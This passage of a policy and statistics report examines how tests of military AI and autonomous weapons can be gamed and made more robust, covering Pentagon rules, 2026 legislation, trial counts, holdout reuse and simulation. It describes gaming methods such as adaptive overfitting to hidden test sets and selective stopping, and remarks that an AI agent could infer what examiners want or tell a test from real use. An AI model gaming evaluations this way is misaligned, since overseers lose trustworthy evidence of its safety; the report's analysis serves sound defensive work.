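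A programme can skip the senior review if its weapon fits one of four exemptions. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to have an autonomous mode. The next two cover operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment, not people: one is for defending bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and the other is for defending uncrewed vehicles on operations. The last covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might. All exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

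The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons seems the easiest to abuse, because it depends on how a force intends to use the weapon. An office could declare that operators will always pick a loitering munition's targets, even if the munition already carries software that can pick them and a change of settings would turn it on.

The directive partly anticipates this with rules that create a written record, though they rely on someone reading it. Acquisition guidance must require a written determination that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in ways that go beyond its exemption.

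The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the testing requirements, in cases of urgent military need. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, the department must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, propose also requiring the department to report when a waiver outlasts its expected duration. Otherwise an urgent exception could continue for years with little scrutiny.

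### Four sets of data

The most specific protection against gaming is in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024). It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers how operational testers should handle systems that contain AI. It divides the data for a learned model into four sets.

| Data set | What it is for | Where it comes from | Do developers see it? |
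|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Real or artificial data | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | The same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Measuring what the trained model can and cannot do | Possibly the same population again | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how the model would perform in operations | Realistic military scenarios, including conditions absent from training | No |

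In engineering, validation means showing that a weapon serves its purpose. A good score on a "validation set", which developers use to adjust a model, does not show this.

Developers share the ordinary test set with the government's testers so that both can measure the model the same way. This helps settle disputes, but developers can also tune a model to a test they can see. The independent test set is meant to prevent this. Developers may not see it, and it must not contain any items from the other three sets. It must also represent real operations, mix familiar kinds of examples with new ones, and allow for false or faulty inputs.

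The ban on shared items is weaker than it sounds, because neighbouring frames of one drone film count as different items. The requirement to include new conditions helps, but testers can still fill much of the set with near-copies. A rule that separated whole vehicles, places and days would be stronger.

The manual gives testers other ways to find such problems. The programme manager must give testers the model's technical specifications and its training data, which they can search for near-copies of test data. Testers also help write contracts that secure access to the developer's models and training methods. They must also define what counts as an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differs from the training data and how closely it matches the expected battlefield. These measures are directly relevant to gaming, but the manual offers them only as examples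 and sets no acceptable values.

The programme manager and the testing organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets. The testers' involvement is reassuring, because the programme manager has an interest in an easy test. The manual does not set criteria for trustworthiness or bar the agent from other work for the programme.

Keeping the independent test set secret also becomes less effective each time the set is reused. The manual allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the required score, which is normal practice, but it does not limit how often they may return to that set. If a munition fails and the testers run the same pictures on a retrained version, the contractor learns which version did better without seeing the pictures. The manual does call for the set to grow over time, which would reduce the problem if testers added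 enough new pictures between attempts.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test methods for it are the most mature. It expressly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". It says it will be updated when procedures for these mature, but gives no date. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued an update.

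For the three kinds of system compared in the previous section, coverage is roughly as follows.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Image recogniser in a loitering munition | Applies | Applies |
| Armed drone's controller, trained by trial and error | Applies | Excluded |
| Language-model agent that proposes targets to a headquarters | Probably does not apply, unless the agent counts as part of a weapon system | Excluded |

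The systems with the most ways to game a test therefore have the least specific rules. A controller can exploit a fault in its simulator, and an agent can infer what its examiners want, but the rule on independent data covers neither. The Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing still applies to these systems, even though the manual excludes them. Extending the rule to them would be hard. A hidden set of pictures is a sensible test of a recogniser, but a controller's actions change its later inputs, so testers would need hidden scenarios and a simulator that the developers had not used for training.

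Leaving these methods out was perhaps more honest than prescribing tests that nobody trusted, but the omission has become harder to defend since the Pentagon launched its network of AI agents for commanders in June 2026. Neither the directive nor the manual requires testers to check whether a system can tell a test from real use.

### The orders of 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. In February and March, the department took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance.

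The order concerns contracts, but it also affects what testing has to cover. A vendor may forbid a use partly because it has never tested the model for it. There is a reasonable case that a government, rather than a company, should decide how its armed forces use lawful tools. If so, the government's own testers have to find the uses for which a model is unfit, but its manual on testing AI has no procedures for generative models.

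Hegseth also favoured speed in his AI strategy memo of the same date, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik and colleagues). This is a poor general rule for certification, though it may hold for an office tool that staff can switch off, because one purpose of the tests is to establish how much risk an untested weapon carries.

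President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the aims include keeping up with AI's capabilities and ensuring that AI systems respect the chain of command. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as of early December no updated directive appears to be public. The department must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they could learn about a new version before the public does.

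Counter-drone weapons already have a faster approval process. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September that tells approving officials to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. The department reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

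There is a good case for this, because a base without working defences is also in danger, and repeating an identical test teaches little. But the memo also directs officials to use test results from other services and agencies to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. The same threat can appear in very different surroundings. A recogniser that separates hostile drones from birds over a desert base may do much worse near a city where hobbyists and delivery companies fly drones every day and hostile drones are a tiny share of the objects it detects.

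The memo also makes it harder for the officials who approve weapons to refuse one that scored well on a questionable test. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office.

### What Congress may add

The main proposal in Congress began as the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. By 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had added language largely based on it to the annual defence bill. The committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has one section on autonomous weapons and AI acquisition and another on human oversight of force.

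Much of the Coons–Reed text would turn the directive's requirements into law, including testing against adaptive adversaries. It would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring this happens. That same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Putting the requirements in law would make them harder for a future secretary to drop, but it would not define "rigorous" more precisely.

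Under the bill as introduced, each verification would expire after three years, whereas the directive sets no time limit on an approval. An expiry date is sensible because enemies adapt, and a recogniser that coped with every decoy known in 2026 may face unfamiliar ones by 2029. But renewal would show little if testers repeated the original trials, because a contractor that has passed a test knows a lot about it. Three years is also a long time for a weapon whose software changes every few weeks.

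Another clause would weaken the protection by counting a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon as verified too, and the bill does not define the phrase. The directive at least lists what to compare, such as algorithms, targets and operating environments. Under the bill, a contractor could have the easiest version of its munition tested and then argue that the others are similar enough.

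The bill's exceptions are broader than the directive's. It would exempt supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on any target, not only on bases and crewed vehicles. It would also exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the Secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. The bill's testing section applies only to systems covered by its general policy, so on a plain reading the statutory duty to test would not cover exempt weapons either. The current directive would still require tests of them, but the Pentagon is rewriting it.

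The finding that a weapon is "safer and more reliable" would itself rest on test scores. If a supervised munition wrongly attacks two objects in 100 trials and an unsupervised munition wrongly attacks one, the difference could easily be luck. It could also come from tired or badly trained operators, and an office that wanted the exemption would have little reason to give the supervised munition its best crew.

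The committee's text adds a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which the introduced bill lacked. Liang reports that it would also require weapons to record the data and logic they use to choose targets. Both would produce evidence that no contractor could have prepared for. But the repository would work only if units reported their own mistakes, and a low number of reports could mean that a weapon is safe or that units are not reporting its failures.

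The House version, which the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year after the bill becomes law to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. Those procedures would help to assign blame after a bad attack, but they would not improve the testing done before a weapon is fielded.

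No final bill had emerged by mid-November. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026), and Congress adjourned for the midterm elections without settling the defence budget. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, as the two chambers had yet to agree on a text and Democrats were about to take control of both. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending.

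Congress has already passed a related requirement in the 2026 act, which directs the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. They worry that this could leave out powerful systems that only a few people use. A recogniser inside a munition may have no individual users, so it would be hard to classify by this measure.

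### Legal review, Britain and NATO

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain and most other NATO members. The United States has not, but its directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

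Article 36 does not specify how to conduct the review, what evidence to use or whether to publish the result. Lawyers reviewing a rifle may need little more than its design and the effects of its bullets. If a weapon chooses its own targets, they have to know how well it distinguishes soldiers from civilians where a force expects to use it, and they usually have to get that information from the testers.

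A legal review can therefore rely on a gamed score. Lawyers who read that a recogniser is 95% accurate may think it tells military objects from civilian ones well, but where military objects are rare, most of what it flags could be civilian. A careful lawyer would ask where the force will use the weapon and might approve it only at sea or in an empty desert. That limit would be valuable, but it would depend on the lawyer asking, because Article 36 contains no rule about test data.

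Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It implements five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility and reliability. The directive emphasises personal accountability. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers for responsible AI, and project teams must manage ethical risks throughout a system's life. An officer who must sign for the risk has a personal reason to ask how a contractor obtained its performance score, but still needs evidence that the contractor did not influence.

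NATO does not certify its members' weapons. It has common technical standards, such as one on the airworthiness of military drones, which covers whether a drone flies safely but not whether it attacks the right target. In 2021 the allies adopted six principles for responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability. A NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still described alliance-wide arrangements for testing AI as something to build. For now, an ally that buys another ally's munition must rely on the seller's tests or run its own.

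### A tuned munition under these rules

These rules would deal with gaming differently. Suppose a contractor has trained a munition's recogniser on pictures of the government's test range. It identifies 95% of vehicles there but only 70% elsewhere, and the requirement is 80%.

The directive's demand for rigorous testing would not necessarily expose the difference between performance on the range and in the field. Testers could run hundreds of careful trials on the range, with real vehicles and typical operators, and accurately report a score of 95%. More trials there would make them more certain of that score without showing how the weapon performs in the field. Senior officials would see a test that met the written standard, lawyers would use the same score, and a renewal test on the same range three years later would confirm it.

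An adaptive adversary might expose the problem by moving the vehicles or hiding them in ways that the contractor had not photographed. The independent test set is more likely to expose it, because it must include unfamiliar conditions, but testers could still miss it if they report only an overall score. If half the pictures came from the range and half from elsewhere, the recogniser would score 82.5% overall and pass. Separate scores would be 95% for familiar places and 70% for unfamiliar ones, and the munition would fail in the unfamiliar places, where a war is more likely. The manual requires both kinds of picture but not separate scores.

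## How many trials are enough, and what does retesting do to the answer?

American rules require rigorous testing of autonomous weapons but let the officials in charge decide how many trials to run. Officials can use statistics to calculate a minimum, but it is often more than they can afford. The minimum also depends on how testers chose, ran and counted the trials, and a programme under pressure can undermine it without falsifying any result.

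### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a loitering munition either succeeds or fails in each trial, and the trials are independent. Call its chance of success *R*, its reliability. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. Testers want a munition that only just falls short of the requirement to have a small chance of passing, at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

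*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*),

rounded up to a whole number. For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, that is −2.996 divided by −0.105, or 28.4, so the munition must get through 29 trials without a failure.

| Required reliability | Trials without failure, 90% confidence | Trials without failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

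Quality engineers call this the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) describes it as one of the most common justifications for the size of a pass-or-fail test. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate that the requirement allows, so cutting the allowed failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. NASA noted that, for explosive devices on spacecraft, a drop in reliability from 99.9% to 99% looks tiny but means ten times as many failures. Such devices work only once, so each test uses one up. If a munition cost $50,000, showing 99.9% reliability would use up about $150 million worth of them.

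The confidence level limits how often a bad munition passes, but it is not the chance that a munition that passed is good. Suppose one design in ten has 99% reliability and the other nine have 90%, which is just too low. The good design has a 75% chance of passing a 29-trial test, and each bad one has a 4.7% chance. Because bad designs are nine times as common, about 36% of the designs that pass are bad.

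That 75% also means that even a munition with 99% reliability has a one-in-four chance of failing the test. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing some failures and running more trials.

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 90% reliable munition passes | Chance that a 99% reliable munition passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 98% |

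### What the trials represent

All these numbers assume that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which a force will use the munition. If testers fly all 29 trials by day, and the munition always works by day and never at night, it will pass, but its reliability would be 50% in a war fought half at night. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that repeating the same conditions shows how much a system's results vary, but not how it would perform across the situations it could meet.

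Trials that cover only some conditions of use support a weaker claim. Suppose testers draw trials at random from conditions that will make up 90% of actual use, and the munition passes. They can claim 90% reliability within those conditions. If they know nothing about the rest, they can claim only 81% overall (0.9 × 0.9).

Testers may also learn less than the number of trials suggests when trials share a day, a crew or a stretch of ground. In the extreme case where the day's weather decides every result, 30 successes spread over three days count as three trials, which support a claim of only 37% reliability at 95% confidence. Testers would have to fly on a fourth day to learn more, because extra flights on the same three days would add nothing.

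### Twenty attempts

A munition with 90% reliability passes the 29-trial test 4.7% of the time. If the programme office can repeat the whole test without improving the munition, the chance of at least one pass in 20 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰, or about 62%.

The office can also abandon each attempt at the first failure, so an attempt with this munition lasts fewer than ten trials on average. The certificate is misleading only because it leaves out the failed attempts. A complete record would show about one failure in every ten trials, which is the munition's true failure rate.

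If officials know there may be 20 attempts, they can keep the total risk at 5% by allowing a risk of only 0.25% on each, which requires 57 trials without a failure instead of 29. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, officials can start at 2.5% and halve the permitted risk each time. The first attempt then needs 36 trials, the second 42 and the third 49. The total risk stays below 5% however long the contractor keeps trying, and each attempt costs more than the last, which gives the contractor a reason to fix the munition before trying again.

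Private rehearsals do not cause this problem. A contractor can run the test 100 times at its own range, and an inadequate munition will still have at most a 4.7% chance of passing a single official test under fresh conditions. The chance rises if the contractor can submit whichever rehearsal went well.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

An office can get a similar advantage within a single test by deciding when to stop after seeing the results. Suppose it plans 29 trials with no failures allowed, and sees one failure. A plan of 46 trials with one failure allowed would also meet the standard, so the office runs 17 more. Either plan is valid if the office chooses it in advance. But switching plans midway gives a munition with 90% reliability a second chance to pass, which raises its total chance from 4.7% to 7.2%. A further extension to 61 trials raises it to 9.0%. With no limit on extensions,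 the munition would be certain to pass eventually, although it might take an enormous number of trials.

Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, warns that the zero-failure formula no longer applies once a failure occurs, and that lowering the confidence level afterwards is bad practice. Testers can still use results as they arrive. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends sequential testing, in which each stage builds on earlier results, and statisticians have known since the 1940s how to do this without increasing the risk.

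One such rule needs only a running tally that starts at 1. Testers multiply the tally by 1.1 after each success and divide it by 10 after each failure, and the munition passes when the tally reaches 20. The tally measures how much better the results fit a reliability of 99% than one of 90%. A success is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely at the higher reliability, and a failure is a tenth as likely. If the true reliability is 90% or less, the tally does not grow on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

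Testers can therefore check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. This requires only a modest number of extra trials. A munition with no failures passes after 32 trials instead of 29, and one with a single failure passes after 57 instead of 46. A munition with 99% reliability passes after about 43 trials on average. The protection holds only if nobody resets the tally after a bad start.

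### Runs that do not count

Military test plans commonly let testers declare a run a "no test" if conditions fell outside the plan, range equipment broke down or instruments lost the data. This is reasonable, because a munition should not fail a trial in which the target drone crashed before the munition arrived. However, people look much harder for a reason to discard a run after a failure than after a success.

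If testers discard half the failures and none of the successes, a munition with 90% reliability passes the 29-trial test about 21% of the time instead of 4.7%. Such a pass would typically involve only one or two discarded runs, each with a plausible explanation. The Army's test agency took a similar risk with the Sergeant York when it excluded trials after they took place.

Written criteria for discarding runs help if testers agree on them before the first trial and apply them to successes as well as failures. They help more if the people applying them see the weather and instrument records but not whether the munition hit. Officials can also recalculate the result with every discarded run counted as a failure. The exclusions do not matter if the munition still passes. Otherwise, the officials are relying on judgements about which runs to exclude as much as on the trials.

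### Fixing a fault and testing again

Retesting after a repair is normal engineering, and a rule against it would encourage contractors to hide faults. The difficulty is how testers count the earlier failures. In some programmes, a scoring conference of officials and engineers can remove a failure from the record if they agree that a later modification would have prevented it.

Suppose a munition fails five times in 50 trials, each time for a different reason, and engineers fix all five faults. If the conference removes the failures, 50 successes out of 50 would seem to support 94% reliability at 95% confidence. But five faults that each appeared only once suggest that many others have not appeared yet. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed estimates the chance that the next trial reveals a new fault as the number of faults seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. Here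 that is 5/50, or 10%, so the repaired munition may be hardly more reliable than the original. If a single fault had caused all five failures, fixing it would probably have made a large difference.

The clean solution is to freeze the repaired version and test it on new trials, counting from zero. If every repaired version is still inadequate, each retest is another chance for one to pass by luck, so the number of trials should rise with each attempt, as it does when an unchanged munition is retested. Testers should also rerun earlier trials that went well, in case the repair has introduced new faults. A new bracket is unlikely to affect how the munition recognises tanks, but retraining the recogniser to cope with snow might make it worse in sand.

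Starting again is expensive, so testers may want to use earlier results. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends Bayesian methods, which combine prior evidence with new data. If testers begin by treating every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, they need 28 successes in a row to be 95% sure that reliability exceeds 90%. If they also count 20 successes from developmental testing, they need only eight more. This is reasonable if the earlier trials were as hard as the new ones. But if the earlier trials took place on a range that the contractor had photographed for training, testers have replaced most of the operational test with an easier one.

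The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) reports substantial gains, especially for reliability, from combining data across developmental tests, operational tests and simulation, and says many programmes could do more of it. A programme that combines data should report how much weight it gave each source and how the answer changes if the earlier results count for half as much, or nothing.

Engineers also plot reliability against time to see whether repairs are working. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) proposes that the Pentagon could require programmes to meet interim goals before operational testing, and treats a large shortfall late in development as a strong sign of a critically deficient system. Such a requirement would keep programmes from entering the final test in the hope of passing by luck. The curves are less trustworthy as forecasts. The Department of Defense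 guidebook warns that most growth models do not account for changes in environment, so a curve that rises steadily in desert tests may be a poor guide to reliability in a forest.

### Reusing a set of test pictures

Repeated attempts are more dangerous when each one reveals a detailed score. A contractor that keeps retesting on the independent test set can use those scores to gradually fit a recogniser to the set without ever seeing its pictures, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. The Pentagon's manual does not prevent this repeated testing.

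Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used pure noise to show how reusing test data can inflate a score. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. They used half the records for training and reserved the other half, the holdout set, for testing. Their simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed related to the label, kept those that showed the same relationship in the holdout set, and combined the 500 strongest into a rule. That rule scored over 63% on the holdout set but about 50% on fresh data. The analyst had followed ordinary practice except in using the holdout set more than once.

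Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the data. For each proposed model, the program compares the score on the training set with the score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering. In the noise experiment, the program prevented the false discovery with a threshold of four percentage points. In a second experiment, where 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried information, the analyst could still find a good rule.

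In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and a reported score could be off by four points, which matters if a recogniser is close to the pass mark.

An official who only needs a yes or no can use a simpler method. Suppose a contractor submits one version after another and learns only whether each has passed. Until the first pass, every answer is "no", so the contractor could have written the whole list of versions in advance. Twenty versions therefore carry the same risk as 20 fixed attempts, and the same correction works. If the contractor instead receives a percentage to one decimal place, there are about 1,000 possible answers each time, and the next version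 can depend on which one came back. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) turns this idea into a method that releases only yes-or-no answers. A bare "no" gives engineers little help in fixing the recogniser, so they need a separate set of pictures for that.

Competitions need to publish scores, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that entrants can use those scores to inflate their results. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of them on each label. Each set kept matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the entrant should reach a published score of about 61% without looking at any of the data, though the same method would score 50% on new labels.

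Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random guesses rarely improve the score by that much, so the attacker learns very little. In their experiment, the attack badly inflated scores on the ordinary leaderboard but barely changed those on the Ladder. Under this attack, the ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of that number's logarithm.

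The protection weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts. In a weapons programme, a contractor and its subcontractors could act as separate accounts if they compare scores. By the same calculation, halving the permitted error takes about eight times as much data, so a government with few labelled pictures from real operations may not have enough to use the Ladder.

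### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

Ordinary reuse of test data has often done less damage than a determined entrant could do with these attacks. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photography competition, the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They suggest that people who use test data only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best already behave much as the Ladder would make them.

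The best evidence comes from image recognition. Researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet sets, but their ranking hardly changed.

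Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could account for only about one point, because the new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures. If models had adapted to the old pictures, later models should have improved less on the new pictures than on the old, since their designers had more past results to learn from. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was a difference in the pictures, and the new ones were apparently slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues selected the easiest candidate pictures, scores returned almost to their original level.

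The old test sets therefore still ranked the models well, but their scores were a poor basis for certification. The top ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the old pictures and 72.2% on the new ones, so with a pass mark of 80% it would have passed on the old set and failed on the new one. Both sets came from the same source, and their builders followed nearly the same instructions, so the sets differed much less than a battlefield will differ from a test range.

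Recent evidence from language models is mixed. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a widely used test. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of overfitting. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone. The ranking's operators disputed parts of Singh and colleagues' analysis.

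A defence contractor is more like Meta than like the academics who reused ImageNet, because it can test many versions privately and a contract may depend on one score. The ImageNet result is a reason not to assume that every reused test is worthless, but it does not show that a reused test can be trusted when one company has a great deal to gain from a good score.

### Covering many conditions with few trials

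Random sampling estimates overall reliability, but it can easily miss an unusual combination of conditions. Suppose the munition's performance depends on light, weather, terrain, target type and camouflage. If each of these five factors has three levels, such as day, dusk and night for light, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A separate 29-trial test of each combination would take 7,047 trials. With 20 factors there would be about 3.5 billion combinations, and the Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system may encounter billions to trillions.

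A pairwise covering design includes every pair of levels from different factors in at least one trial, without testing every full combination. At least one trial therefore combines night with fog, and at least one combines fog with netting. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 pairs of levels to cover. Each trial covers ten of them, one for each pair of factors. Nine trials would be enough if no pairs of levels were repeated, but the smallest known design takes 11.

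A pairwise design may never combine night, fog and netting. There are 270 such three-way combinations, and 11 trials can cover at most 110 of them. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which single settings caused about 40% of failures and pairs of settings another 30%, so a pairwise test would have had a chance to find only about 70%. Combinations of up to three settings accounted for almost 90%. Covering every three-way combination of the five factors takes about 33 trials, still far fewer than the 243 needed to test every full combination. The web server's failure pattern may not hold for a weapon, though, because nobody knows how complicated the interactions inside a learned recogniser are.

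A covering design also does not measure reliability. If the munition fails in half of its attacks in fog at night, and the design includes fog at night only once, that trial has an even chance of missing the problem. Even if the 11 trials were a random sample, 11 successes would support a claim of only 76% reliability at 95% confidence. Testers can use the covering design to look for faults, then random trials to estimate how often the munition will fail. Deliberately trying to cause failures is a separate job for people trying to defeat the weapon.

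The design also cannot include a factor that nobody listed. If the munition fails when smoke drifts across a low sun, and smoke is not a listed factor, tests that completely cover the other factors may still miss the failure. Coverage is still worth measuring. Software testers usually count how much of a program's code their tests have run, but a neural network runs nearly the same code for every picture. NIST therefore suggests that measuring coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate. However, a coverage figure is easy to inflate by leaving awkward factors off the list or dividing them into fewer levels.

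### When simulation can supply the missing trials

Simulation is the obvious way to get thousands more trials. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the weapon's actual software in large numbers of cheap simulations to find where its performance begins to break down, then using the few live trials to test the most informative conditions. If the live results differ from the simulated ones, engineers correct the model and repeat the earlier simulations.

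This is an efficient way to learn how a munition fails, but it makes the live trials an unrepresentative sample. If testers concentrate on conditions where the munition is close to failure, its success rate in live trials will probably be lower than in ordinary use. To estimate reliability, they have to weight each condition by how often a force will meet it. Someone has to choose those weights, and a programme office that gives fog a weight of 2% instead of 20% can raise the estimate without changing the munition.

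The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. IDA notes that models have become much more sophisticated since 1994, but that this has not settled how much simulation changes the amount of live testing required. The answer depends on the simulator, as a simple calculation shows. If testers reproduce each live trial in the simulator, they can estimate reliability as the success rate over all simulated runs plus the average difference between the matched results (live minus simulated).

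The gain depends on how often the simulator agrees with live trials. For a munition with 90% reliability, the variance of a single live result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the simulator disagrees with reality in 5% of trials, equally often in each direction, the variance of the difference between live and simulated results is 0.05. With enough simulated runs, 100 matched live trials are then about as informative as 180 ordinary ones, so the simulator reduces the number of live trials needed by less than half. If it disagrees in only 1% of trials, 100 matched trials are about as informative as 900 ordinary ones.

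No number of simulated runs can make up for too few live trials. Suppose a munition succeeds in a million simulated attacks and in all 29 live ones. The simulator predicted all 29 live results correctly, but by the zero-failure rule this shows with 95% confidence only that its predictions are right at least 90% of the time. The simulated and live results together therefore support a claim of 90% reliability, the same as the 29 live trials alone. The simulation may still have helped testers find faults or choose the live conditions.

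The guidebook also advises testers to compare the variability of live and simulated results as well as their means. Suppose a warhead destroys its target if it lands within five metres, and the average miss is four metres both live and in simulation. If the standard deviation is half a metre in the simulator and a metre and a half in reality, and misses are roughly normally distributed, the simulator predicts that about 2% of shots will land too far away, when the true figure is about 25%.

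A common mistake is to accept a simulator because a statistical test found no significant difference between its predictions and the live results. Suppose the simulator predicts 95% success, the true rate is 80%, and the office runs ten live trials. At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect a shortfall only if the munition succeeded seven times or fewer. It would succeed eight times or more in 68% of such tests, and the office could then truthfully report that the live data were consistent with the simulator. This standard rewards an office for running fewer live trials, because a smaller test is less likely to expose a bad simulator. It would be better to require the office to show that the simulator's error is below a stated limit, which takes more trials.

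Engineers can overfit a simulator to live trials just as a contractor can overfit a recogniser to pictures. They may adjust the simulated drag, sensor noise and target behaviour until the simulator reproduces all ten flights, then present the match as validation. To prevent this, testers can leave some flights out of the data used for adjustment, or have engineers record their predictions before the munition flies. The guidebook also recommends independent, government-owned simulators, to separate the evaluation from the developer's goals.

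Testers can trust even a well-checked simulator only in conditions similar to those of the live trials used to check it. If its results match live trials over dry grassland, that is decent evidence that it will be accurate over other dry grassland. For wet snow, testers have to rely on the physics in the model, which may describe the munition's flight very well without describing its neural network's behaviour at all. They would learn more from a few live trials in the snow than from another million simulated ones.

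## How can a test be designed to resist gaming?

More trials make a score more precise, but a contractor that knows what the trials will contain can still prepare for those trials alone. Testers can make this harder in several ways. Each addresses a particular weakness and has its own drawback, so programme managers have to decide which weakness concerns them most.

Before taking any other step, officials can do what *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) calls pre-gaming, which takes little effort. They imagine how someone would exploit a metric before adopting it, then change the metric or the conditions attached to it. An engineer invited to cheat on the unmanned ground vehicle's formation requirement would probably think within minutes of following the slowest truck. Manheim warns against responding by prescribing exactly how to do the job, because that also rules out better ways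 of doing it.

### Hidden test data

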